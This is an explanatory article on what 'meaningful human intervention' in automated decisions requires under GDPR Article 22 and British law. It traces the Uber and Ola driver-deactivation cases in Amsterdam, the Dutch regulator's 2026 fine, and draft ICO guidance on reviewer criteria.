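# Meaningful human intervention on highly automated platforms: what the phrase requires in practice

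## What meaningful human intervention means and where the rule comes from

Meaningful human intervention is a requirement in data protection law, and a promise in many company policies, that a person, not software alone, decides or reviews matters that seriously affect someone. Its best-known legal source is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that software alone makes about people. Regulators supplied the word "meaningful", which does not appear in the article, to deal with companies that have someone simply confirm whatever the software has decided.

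A driver in France might earn a living through Uber, the ride-hailing company, until software detects a pattern in the driver's trips that looks like fraud and deactivates the account, temporarily or permanently. While the account is deactivated, the driver earns nothing through the app. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed against the fine.

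Suppose Uber had placed an employee between the software and the driver. Clicking "confirm" two hundred times an hour would surely be too little for the decision to count as a human one. Reinvestigating every trip from scratch would surely be enough, but few platforms would pay for it. The required level of review has to fall somewhere in between.

### Why the human is expensive

A highly automated platform is a business whose software handles each extra user at almost no cost. Human review, however, takes staff time for every case. If a platform makes a million account decisions a year and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 83,000 hours, or the work of about 50 full-time employees. At ten million decisions, the platform needs about 500 reviewers, while its software costs hardly rise.

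The cost of human review is the number of cases reviewed, times the minutes spent on each, times the reviewers' wage per minute. A company that wants to keep a human in the process and still save money can therefore send fewer cases to reviewers or give them less time per case. Neither is improper in itself, but if the company takes either too far, the reviewers no longer make a difference to the decisions.

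### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It explicitly includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article applies only when three conditions are all met.

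The rule applies only if there is a decision, a term the GDPR doesn't define. The Court read it broadly, so it can cover even the calculation of a credit score. Closing a driver's account clearly counts. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in 2023 and also counted assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions.

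Article 22 applies only if the decision also rests solely on automated processing. The main guide on this point is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251, 2017), issued by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities. In the guidelines' example, software in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. That decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply.

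Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a housing benefit has a legal effect. The Working Party listed decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places as similarly significant, while most targeted advertising does not qualify. Deactivation easily meets the requirement. The French data protection authority, CNIL, pointed out in *Automated decisions* (2026) that a blocked driver can no longer take rides or earn from them.

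For some years lawyers disagreed about what follows when all three conditions hold. The article uses the word "right", which might mean only that people can object if they want to. The Working Party read it as a general prohibition. *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that this reading turned a simple right to opt out into a ban, harming organisations that use such tools at scale. The Court sided with the Working Party in 2023. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, and a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

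The ban protects people who don't know that software is making decisions about them and so wouldn't know to opt out. The Dutch authority found that Uber had not told its drivers enough about such decisions.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the European Commission has since tried to move away from the prohibition reading. The Commission's proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The member states' governments seem to have had little interest in it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says a draft of their position appeared to drop the rewrite of Article 22. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed their final position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The existing article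 remains in force until the two sides agree on a text.

### The exceptions, and what a company owes under them

The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone when this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

A platform will naturally invoke the contract exception for automated deactivation, but it seems doubtful that volume alone could justify leaving people out of those decisions. The Working Party accepted that "Routine human involvement can sometimes be impractical or impossible" because of the quantity of data. Its example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and uses software to sift out the irrelevant ones. But it also held that automation isn't "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The example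 doesn't fit deactivation well either, because the employer can't control how many people apply and the software only produces a shortlist, whereas a platform that closes an account ends an income that someone already has. The platform also closes far fewer accounts than it handles trips.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain safeguards, and the Court held that these include the same rights. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership.

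A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out what to contest. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too weak. *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025) summarises the Court of Justice's ruling in her case (C-203/22). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

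A driver could use this ruling to ask which trips counted as suspicious and whether the account would have stayed open without them. The answers would give the driver something specific to raise with a human reviewer, beyond simply denying fraud.

### How "meaningful" entered a rule from 1978

The rule goes back to a French data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that involved assessing human behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU extended the idea well beyond courts in 1995, when Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018, kept this right in Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling. Rijo traces this history.

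All these versions depend on the word "solely", which creates a loophole. If a decision falls outside the rule as soon as a human takes part, the easiest way to comply is to give a human the smallest possible part in it.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

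Under these conditions, an outsourced agent who can only escalate a deactivated driver's case lacks authority. A reviewer who sees the fraud score but not the trips behind it isn't considering all the relevant data. Competence presumably means knowing enough about how drivers work, and how the software goes wrong, to recognise an innocent explanation. But the Working Party set no minimum time per case and no share of decisions that a reviewer should change, and its guidelines interpret the law but are not law themselves. National regulators have since filled in much of the detail. Britain has gone further and written "meaningful human involvement" into its own version of the GDPR, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows.

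### When the score is already the decision

A reviewer could have authority, competence and all the data, and still follow the machine nearly every time. The Court of Justice came close to addressing this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

A lender turned down a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad explanation of how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also maintained that it made no decisions itself, because its clients decided about contracts.

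The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself the automated decision when the bank draws so strongly on the score that it plays a determining role. The referring German court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation, having decided nothing, and the bank could give none, since it generally doesn't know how the score was produced.

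This weakens the position of any reviewer placed after a score. The Court's reasoning depended on how the bank behaved when it received a bad score, not on whether an employee had signed the refusal or what that employee was entitled to do. By the same logic, if a platform's staff have full power to overrule a fraud score but almost never do, the score itself may count as the decision. On the day of the ruling, the Hamburg data protection commissioner drew a similar parallel between credit agencies' scores and AI systems that do the preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

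This reasoning applies less directly to platforms. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and its concern about a gap in protection depends on that. At a platform, the same company usually runs the software and employs the reviewer, so it can't claim ignorance of its own score. Platform cases depend mostly on the Working Party's rule against token involvement.

Nathan Genicot observed in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that, under this test, the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, which the agency can hardly know in advance. A related difficulty arises within a single company. Reviewers who agree with the software 98 times in 100 may be rubber-stamping, or they may be checking carefully behind software that is usually right. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which, so somebody has to look at what the reviewers examined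 and what happened in the cases where the software was wrong.

### Before the decision or after it

So far, "human" has referred to two different roles. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) separates them most clearly. It is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator. Human involvement is a person's part in making a decision before it takes effect. If it is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated and the special rules don't apply. Human intervention is a safeguard for decisions that software has already made alone. The affected person asks for it, and a human with the power to change the outcome reviews that one case. Spot checks by the company don't count as intervention because the affected person didn't request them.

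Most people and most official texts don't use the term this way. The GDPR's preamble uses "human intervention" in both senses within a single paragraph. WP251 uses "meaningful intervention" for what bank staff do before a mortgage decision. CNIL described Uber's deactivations as decisions with a "complete absence of human intervention", meaning nobody took part beforehand. Dutch guidance also uses the term for both stages.

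Human review takes far fewer people if it happens only after a complaint. On the earlier figures, examining all million decisions in advance takes about fifty people. If software decides and two people in a hundred complain, reviewing the complaints at the same five minutes each takes one person. A platform under pressure to keep labour costs down will prefer to review only the complaints, but Article 22 permits this only where one of the exceptions applies.

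Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said Uber's deactivations "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber replied that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That doesn't answer Verdier's objection if the reviews came only after the accounts had closed. Under the ICO draft, a company has up to a month to act on a request for intervention, or up to three months if the case is complex. A driver whom the software has wrongly flagged could be locked out of the app for all of that time.

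## Uber and Ola: drivers deactivated by fraud software and ratings

Uber says people review the cases its software flags before it permanently deactivates a driver's account. Since 2021, two Amsterdam courts and the Dutch data protection authority have examined how Uber deactivated drivers. They reached different conclusions, mostly because they had different evidence of what the people involved did. Drivers also sued Ola, mainly over pay and how it allocated rides.

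### From a fraud signal to a closed account

A deactivation for fraud began with software called ERAF, which checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's summary of the 2023 appeal ruling. Sterling of Reuters mentions drivers suspected of taking needless detours to inflate fares, or of accepting trips they didn't intend to complete.

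The software then automatically blocked the account, temporarily at this stage, so the driver could take no more trips. The signal went to Uber's operational risk team in Kraków, Poland. According to Uber, as reported by the law firm De Clercq, this specialised team used internal protocols and its own experience to investigate each signal and confirm or rule out fraud. The protocols required staff to consider facts beyond the software's output. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently, according to WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021*.

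Uber then sent the driver a message. Four drivers took their deactivations to the appeal court, and three of them had received messages that didn't specify what they had done wrong. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts.

When a driver's customer ratings fell too low, Uber's software temporarily blocked the account. If the ratings stayed low, the block became permanent. The Dutch authority found no human involvement at either stage, though Uber disputes this for the permanent blocks.

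This sequence combines lawsuits by a handful of drivers, most of them British, with an investigation prompted by French drivers, so some drivers may not have gone through every step. On paper, the fraud procedure looks like a sound form of alert-triggered review, in which software scans everything and people see only the cases it flags. It had specialised staff, a duty to look beyond the score and a requirement that two people agree. The courts had to decide whether any of this happened in practice.

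### Two rulings in 2021, each with one side silent

The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported the drivers' lawsuits in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in three cases, one about Uber's deactivations and two about the data that Uber and Ola held on their drivers.

In the deactivation case, Uber described its risk team's work, and the drivers did not contest the description. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that under Dutch civil procedure, a statement the other side does not contest counts as proven. The court therefore concluded that software had not decided alone. It also refused the drivers an explanation of how the fraud software worked, because it limited the right to such an explanation to solely automated decisions.

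The three scholars considered the outcome clear-cut, since "a whole team took the decisions". But the court's only evidence of how the team worked was Uber's own description. To get information about the software, the drivers also had to show that it had decided alone, which was hard to do without that information. ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps gig workers obtain their data, objected to this burden of proof, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

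Another judgment from the same court, reported in April 2021, had the opposite result. The court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, five of them British, because Uber had removed them through decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", as IAPP noted. This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't appear. Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before, and complained that the judgment was "automatic and not considered".

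Uber had a point. Neither ruling is much evidence of the quality of human review at Uber. In the deactivation case the drivers did not challenge Uber's account of its review, and in the default case Uber did not appear, so it gave no account.

A fraud finding that nobody has properly checked can also keep a driver from working for other companies. London's transport regulator received a report about Abdifatah Abdalla, one of the reinstated drivers, after Uber dismissed the driver for alleged fraud. A London magistrates' court later ordered the regulator to reinstate Abdalla's licence, according to ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm*.

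### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three March cases on 4 April 2023. This time the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention and that Uber had given them no chance to respond. Uber again relied on its two risk-team employees and their protocols.

The court found that Uber had decided three of the four drivers' deactivations solely by automated means, in breach of Article 22. Uber claimed that its Kraków staff had investigated every case by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* translates the ruling.

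Uber didn't explain to the court how its employees had influenced the decisions. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side of the story. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Uber also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a temporary block and the driver's answers decided whether they lost their account.

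If the software ever made mistakes and the team caught them, some of those conversations should have ended with the driver back at work, and Uber could have cited those cases. Fear of helping fraudsters may explain why it cited none, since Uber made that argument about the workings of its software. But it could have said how many blocks staff had lifted without revealing the rules that triggered them.

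The two-person rule didn't help Uber either. Two employees who each glance at the same fraud signal and agree with it add very little, and their agreement looks the same in the records as if they had spent an hour reviewing the trips.

### Who has to prove that a review took place

A claimant who says that software alone made a decision ordinarily has to prove it, but the appeal judgment seems to have made this easier. A lecture slide on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, includes the question of whether the court partly reversed the burden of proof.

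A less dramatic reading is that the court left the burden of proof with the drivers but still expected a detailed answer from Uber. A court can do this, particularly when only the defendant knows the facts. According to BDK Advokati's summary, Uber had not sufficiently disputed or explained the points the drivers raised. Uber could have produced the case files from its Kraków office, which the drivers could not see. Under the GDPR, companies must in any case be able to demonstrate that they comply.

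Whichever reading is right, a company that relies on human review now has good reason to record it. A useful file on a fraud case would show when the reviewer opened the case, which trips they examined, what the driver said, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the software. The company could also record its override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change. A file can show that someone looked at a driver's trips, but even a reviewer who always agrees with the software can fill one in. An override rate of, say, 8% shows that reviewers sometimes change the outcome, but not how they handled a particular driver's case. A platform that wants to persuade a court probably needs both, although the Amsterdam court set no minimum for either.

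Uber's defence was also hard to reconcile with its own privacy notice. In the notice for the period the court examined, Uber told users that it used automated decision-making for purposes such as deactivating people who had engaged in fraud.

### The driver who lost

The fourth driver's claim failed because Uber had held a personal interview with the driver before the deactivation. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court thought it made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. The message to the driver had also described the behaviour that led to the deactivation.

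An interview with the driver is sensible evidence of meaningful human intervention to look for. A detour might have an innocent explanation that only the driver may know, such as a closed road or a passenger who wanted to stop at a cash machine, and a reviewer who relies only on the software's output will miss it.

Still, the court accepted fairly weak evidence of human intervention. An interview shows that an employee and a driver talked, but not that the employee had the authority to keep the account open or would have done so after a convincing answer. A platform could meet this standard with a scripted phone call that always ends in deactivation. Because nobody contested the interview, the court didn't have to consider that possibility, and a later court might well ask for more evidence.

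The driver also lost the claim to an explanation of the software. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human ultimately makes, and the person affected has just as much interest in knowing how that software works. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

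The objection seems strong. Under the Amsterdam approach, a driver who gets a human reviewer to talk to loses the information that would make the conversation useful. Even after hearing the driver, the reviewer may also rely heavily on a fraud score that neither of them understands.

The court required the companies to tell the three successful drivers which factors they had taken into account and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons for the decisions. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court answered that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since they could disclose part of the information.

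In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not properly explained the automated decision to dismiss two of the drivers. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### Rides, prices, ratings and pay deductions

The other two cases were about decisions that Uber and Ola make far more often than deactivations. The companies couldn't cite a risk team's involvement in these decisions, and the parties argued about whether the decisions affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

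In 2021 the District Court mostly found that the automated systems at Uber and Ola did not affect drivers significantly. It accepted that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers had some influence on drivers' work, but considered it too small. It reached much the same conclusion about three Ola systems, which built earnings profiles of drivers, detected irregularities and assigned trips.

Ola's pay deductions were the exception. If Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it automatically deducted a penalty from the driver's pay. The court found this significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. To the knowledge of Gellert and colleagues, this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to an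 explanation of an automated decision. They added that Ola would probably also have to let drivers ask a person to reconsider a deduction.

A driver who loses €15 to a deduction on a ride can see the loss and cite the contract. If the matching system offers a driver slightly worse rides all year, the driver may lose far more, but it's hard to identify any one decision that caused the loss.

The drivers did much better at the Court of Appeal, which granted most of their requests. They had asked Uber about its matching system, upfront pricing and average ratings, and Ola about its fraud probability score, earnings profiles and allocation of rides. The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions with significant effects, and found that matching, pricing, ratings and the fraud score met both conditions. The ruling on the fraud score matters most for deactivation, because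 it means that a driver may be entitled to an explanation of a suspicion even before anyone acts on it.

If ride allocation is an automated decision with significant effects, the platform cannot use prior review, because nobody can examine every ride offer before it takes effect while passengers wait. It must instead rely on an exception in Article 22, most plausibly that automation is necessary for its contract with the driver, and let drivers ask for human intervention afterwards.

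A pending class action in the Netherlands challenges how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, argues that Uber does both unlawfully and that no exception applies. The foundation wants compensation for people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom. It relies on a preliminary estimate by the economic consultancy Oxera, which found that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset had come to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British dataset the figures were 66.7% and £5,337. These figures come from one party, and no court has tested them. If they are roughly right, automated pricing costs many drivers about as much as being deactivated for several weeks.

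### The fine of August 2026

The lawsuits concerned individual drivers, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could examine the practice as a whole. On 21 August 2026 it announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. CNIL, the French data protection authority, says the group filed the complaint with it in 2020 and extended it in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information given to drivers and €290 million in 2024 over data transfers to the United States, both based on the same complaint.

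The authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had used automated means to deactivate accounts temporarily for suspected fraud. Uber had also automatically deactivated accounts for low ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) interprets the authority's position to be that telling a driver an account is closed doesn't satisfy the duty to inform. Drivers are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

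These findings don't include permanent deactivation for fraud, which the appeal court had condemned in 2023. The two results can be reconciled. The court ruled on three drivers and counted Uber's lack of evidence against it. The authority investigated a different group, and may have seen signs of a real check in Kraków or found the automatic blocks enough to support its decision. That decision concerns the period before any reviewer had opened the file, so it doesn't clear Uber's fraud reviews.

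Rijo puts Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of turnover, or about €1.78 billion here, so the authority imposed a little under half the maximum. Only Meta's €1.2 billion fine of 2023 was larger. The authority did not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform, so it is unclear how much Uber was fined for leaving humans out of the decisions.

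### Uber's defence

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. The company said the authority had looked at "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber also said that it takes decisions affecting drivers' earnings extremely seriously, and that its safeguards include human reviews and the chance to appeal.

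Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. A court could settle that dispute from Uber's records, if Uber kept any that show what a reviewer did.

Uber also argued that few drivers were affected. Sterling reports that Uber deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. This figure is a poor measure of the total number of people affected, because it covers only one year of the period from 2018 to 2022 and leaves out every driver whom the software temporarily blocked on suspicion of fraud.

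The small number of drivers also undermines any argument that human review would have been too expensive. One employee spending a full hour on each of the 126 drivers would have finished in about three weeks. Even a platform that handles an enormous number of trips may close few enough accounts for low ratings to review each one carefully.

According to the European Data Protection Board, no court had given a final decision on the fine as of 8 October 2026, and Uber has stopped the violations. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

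### May software suspend first?

The finding on temporary fraud blocks is the most debatable part of the Dutch decision. If a driver is inflating fares at ten in the evening and the fraud team starts work at eight the next morning, waiting for a human lets the fraud continue for ten more hours. Blocking the account immediately would stop any fraud, but an honest driver blocked by mistake would lose income.

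The authority's reasoning leaves platforms little room to block a driver first and review the case later. If a temporary block significantly affects the driver, it is a separate decision, and a review the next morning is too late to make it a human decision. That review can count as human intervention only in the permanent deactivation. The law firm Pearl Cohen likewise considered it decisive that no person intervened before the software's decision took effect.

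A brief block may still affect a driver significantly, though Uber's best reply is probably that it doesn't. The European guidelines on Article 22 list a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of a significant effect, and a twenty-minute block on a quiet afternoon would surely fall short of that. But they list other signs too, and a driver who loses a Saturday night may have trouble paying the rent. Saying that blocks are "usually brief" also doesn't show how long the others lasted. Unless the platform lifts a block automatically after a fixed time, neither the platform nor the driver knows at the start whether it will be brief.

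A platform could instead accept that the block is an automated decision and argue that it is necessary for the contract. This argument would fail if a milder measure worked nearly as well. A milder measure seems available for needless detours, since Uber could withhold the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working until someone has reviewed the case. Drivers who accept trips without meaning to complete them annoy passengers, but the harm in a single night is limited. The argument is much stronger when a stranger seems to be using a driver's account, because passengers' safety is at stake and withholding money doesn't protect them. The GDPR's preamble also mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions, so legislators could expressly permit urgent blocks and attach conditions. EU legislators have since addressed platform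 workers' accounts separately in the Platform Work Directive.

Some simple arithmetic helps to show when blocking first is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged driver really is committing fraud, *L* the loss per hour if the fraud continues, and *E* the hourly earnings that an honest driver loses when blocked. For each hour until a person looks, blocking prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L* and causes an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *E*. On these terms it does less harm than waiting if

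*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *E*.

If the software is right about 80% of flagged drivers and an honest driver earns €20 an hour, blocking makes sense once fraud costs more than €5 an hour. If it is right about only half of them, fraud has to cost more than €20 an hour. The length of the block doesn't change these thresholds, but it determines how much honest drivers lose. With 1,000 flagged drivers, of whom 200 are honest, a block of one working hour costs the honest drivers €4,000 in total. A block of 24 working hours, or about three days, costs them €96,000.

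Article 22 doesn't contain this formula, and adding up euros treats a loss to Uber as equal to the same loss to a driver, who can afford it much less. But a platform that can't estimate *p* can hardly claim that automatic blocks are necessary. To estimate *p*, it has to record how often careful reviewers find the software wrong, and the Amsterdam court didn't get those figures.

Uber's own account of its process weakens the case for blocking drivers before a review. If the Kraków team really investigated every fraud signal, checking before the block would have required faster reviews but no additional ones. Faster reviews cost more, because a team that must respond within minutes needs staff at night and will have some people idle when few signals come in. But that extra cost comes from covering more hours and has little to do with the millions of trips the software scans. Uber has ended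 the automatic deactivations and still operates in Europe, which also suggests that it could do without them, although this would be weaker evidence if Uber had merely added a hurried employee to check the same signals.

Low ratings are not an emergency, because a driver's average falls over many trips and the platform can track the decline. The platform has ample time to warn the driver and have someone read the reviews before deactivating the account. That person might notice that passengers were complaining about prices or traffic.

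A platform that has grounds to block a driver before reviewing the case can still limit the damage. It can tell the driver at once which trips look suspicious, set a deadline for the review and restore the account if no one has looked at the case by then. It could also pay cleared drivers for the hours they lost. Slow reviews would then cost the company money, which would give it a reason to hire enough reviewers.

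## How British, Dutch and Californian regulators define meaningful involvement

Even if a fraud reviewer had checked every decision Uber's software made about drivers' accounts, that person would have had to do enough for the decisions to count as human. Regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and California have each written down what that requires. All three want a reviewer who understands the software's output, looks at the relevant information and can change the result, and none sets a minimum time. They differ more in what happens to a company whose reviewer doesn't meet the standard.

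### Britain drops the general prohibition

Britain kept the GDPR, including the prohibition in Article 22, as domestic law when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. They don't apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

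A platform in Britain can now let software deactivate a driver without showing that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by consent. But it must tell the driver about the decision and let the driver comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Automated decisions that use sensitive data are still banned, with exceptions. The ban matters to a platform that locks drivers out after a failed face scan, because biometric data used to identify someone is sensitive.

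The Act lets the police leave a decision to software and skip the safeguards where informing a suspect would harm an investigation. The police must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks for a review. A similar duty would suit platforms' urgent fraud blocks, since a driver wouldn't have to complain before someone looked at the case.

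Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore declare a quick click sufficient even if the regulator disagreed.

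The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would take EU law a smaller step in the same direction. The text, which Rijo (2026) dates to November 2025 in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, would keep the three exceptions in Article 22 but loosen the one for contracts. Software could decide alone where the decision is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made it. That would remove one of the best arguments against automated deactivation, that the platform could have asked a person. The driver would still have a right to human intervention afterwards.

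White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' governments will take the position they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) into three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission. If that position leaves Article 22 unchanged, as EDRi expected, the Commission's wording will probably survive only if the Parliament supports it.

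### Five British criteria, for every case

The British regulator interpreted the new test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
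- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A junior employee whose recommendations the manager usually follows has influence over decisions without having authority over them. A manager may also have authority under company policy but no influence over a result, because the software offers no way to enter a different one.

The regulator wants the reviewer to apply these criteria every time. If a platform carefully reviews 5% of its deactivations, the other 95% are still solely automated, though the spot checks can help it find faults in its software. Entering the data doesn't count as human involvement, and neither does designing the software, because the designers finish long before any driver's case comes up.

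In the draft's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This case is easy because the record is short and the manager can ask the employee what happened.

The draft may also leave a gap. Under it, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision of its own. A platform might argue that "close every account rated below 4.6" is such a rule. The argument seems weak, because an average rating, unlike a card type, evaluates a person. The regulator does count it as a decision when a lettings platform's software weighs landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and other signals. But a rating threshold alone falls between these two examples, and it would help if the final guidance settled how to treat it.

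These criteria come from a consultation draft, which the regulator regards as an interim step towards a statutory code of practice. The code wasn't final in October 2026, when the regulator was still collecting evidence for it (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

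### What employers thought they were doing

A company can easily believe it meets such criteria when it doesn't. The ICO asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools, and most answered that the tools only supported their decisions. Software gave each candidate a "fit" score, and a hiring manager used a dashboard of these scores to choose who went through. *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to read the low scorers' answers.

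In one case, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review all of them and could open every candidate's answers, but looked mainly at the greens, read some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button.

The candidates who most needed a human reviewer were the ones who didn't get one. The same could happen with drivers' accounts, and average review times would not show it. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 20 doubtful cases and three seconds on each of 80 high-scoring ones, the average looks adequate at about two minutes per case, but four in five drivers have had no real review.

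The regulator told employers they could either provide meaningful involvement for every candidate or accept that software is making the decisions and apply the safeguards. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

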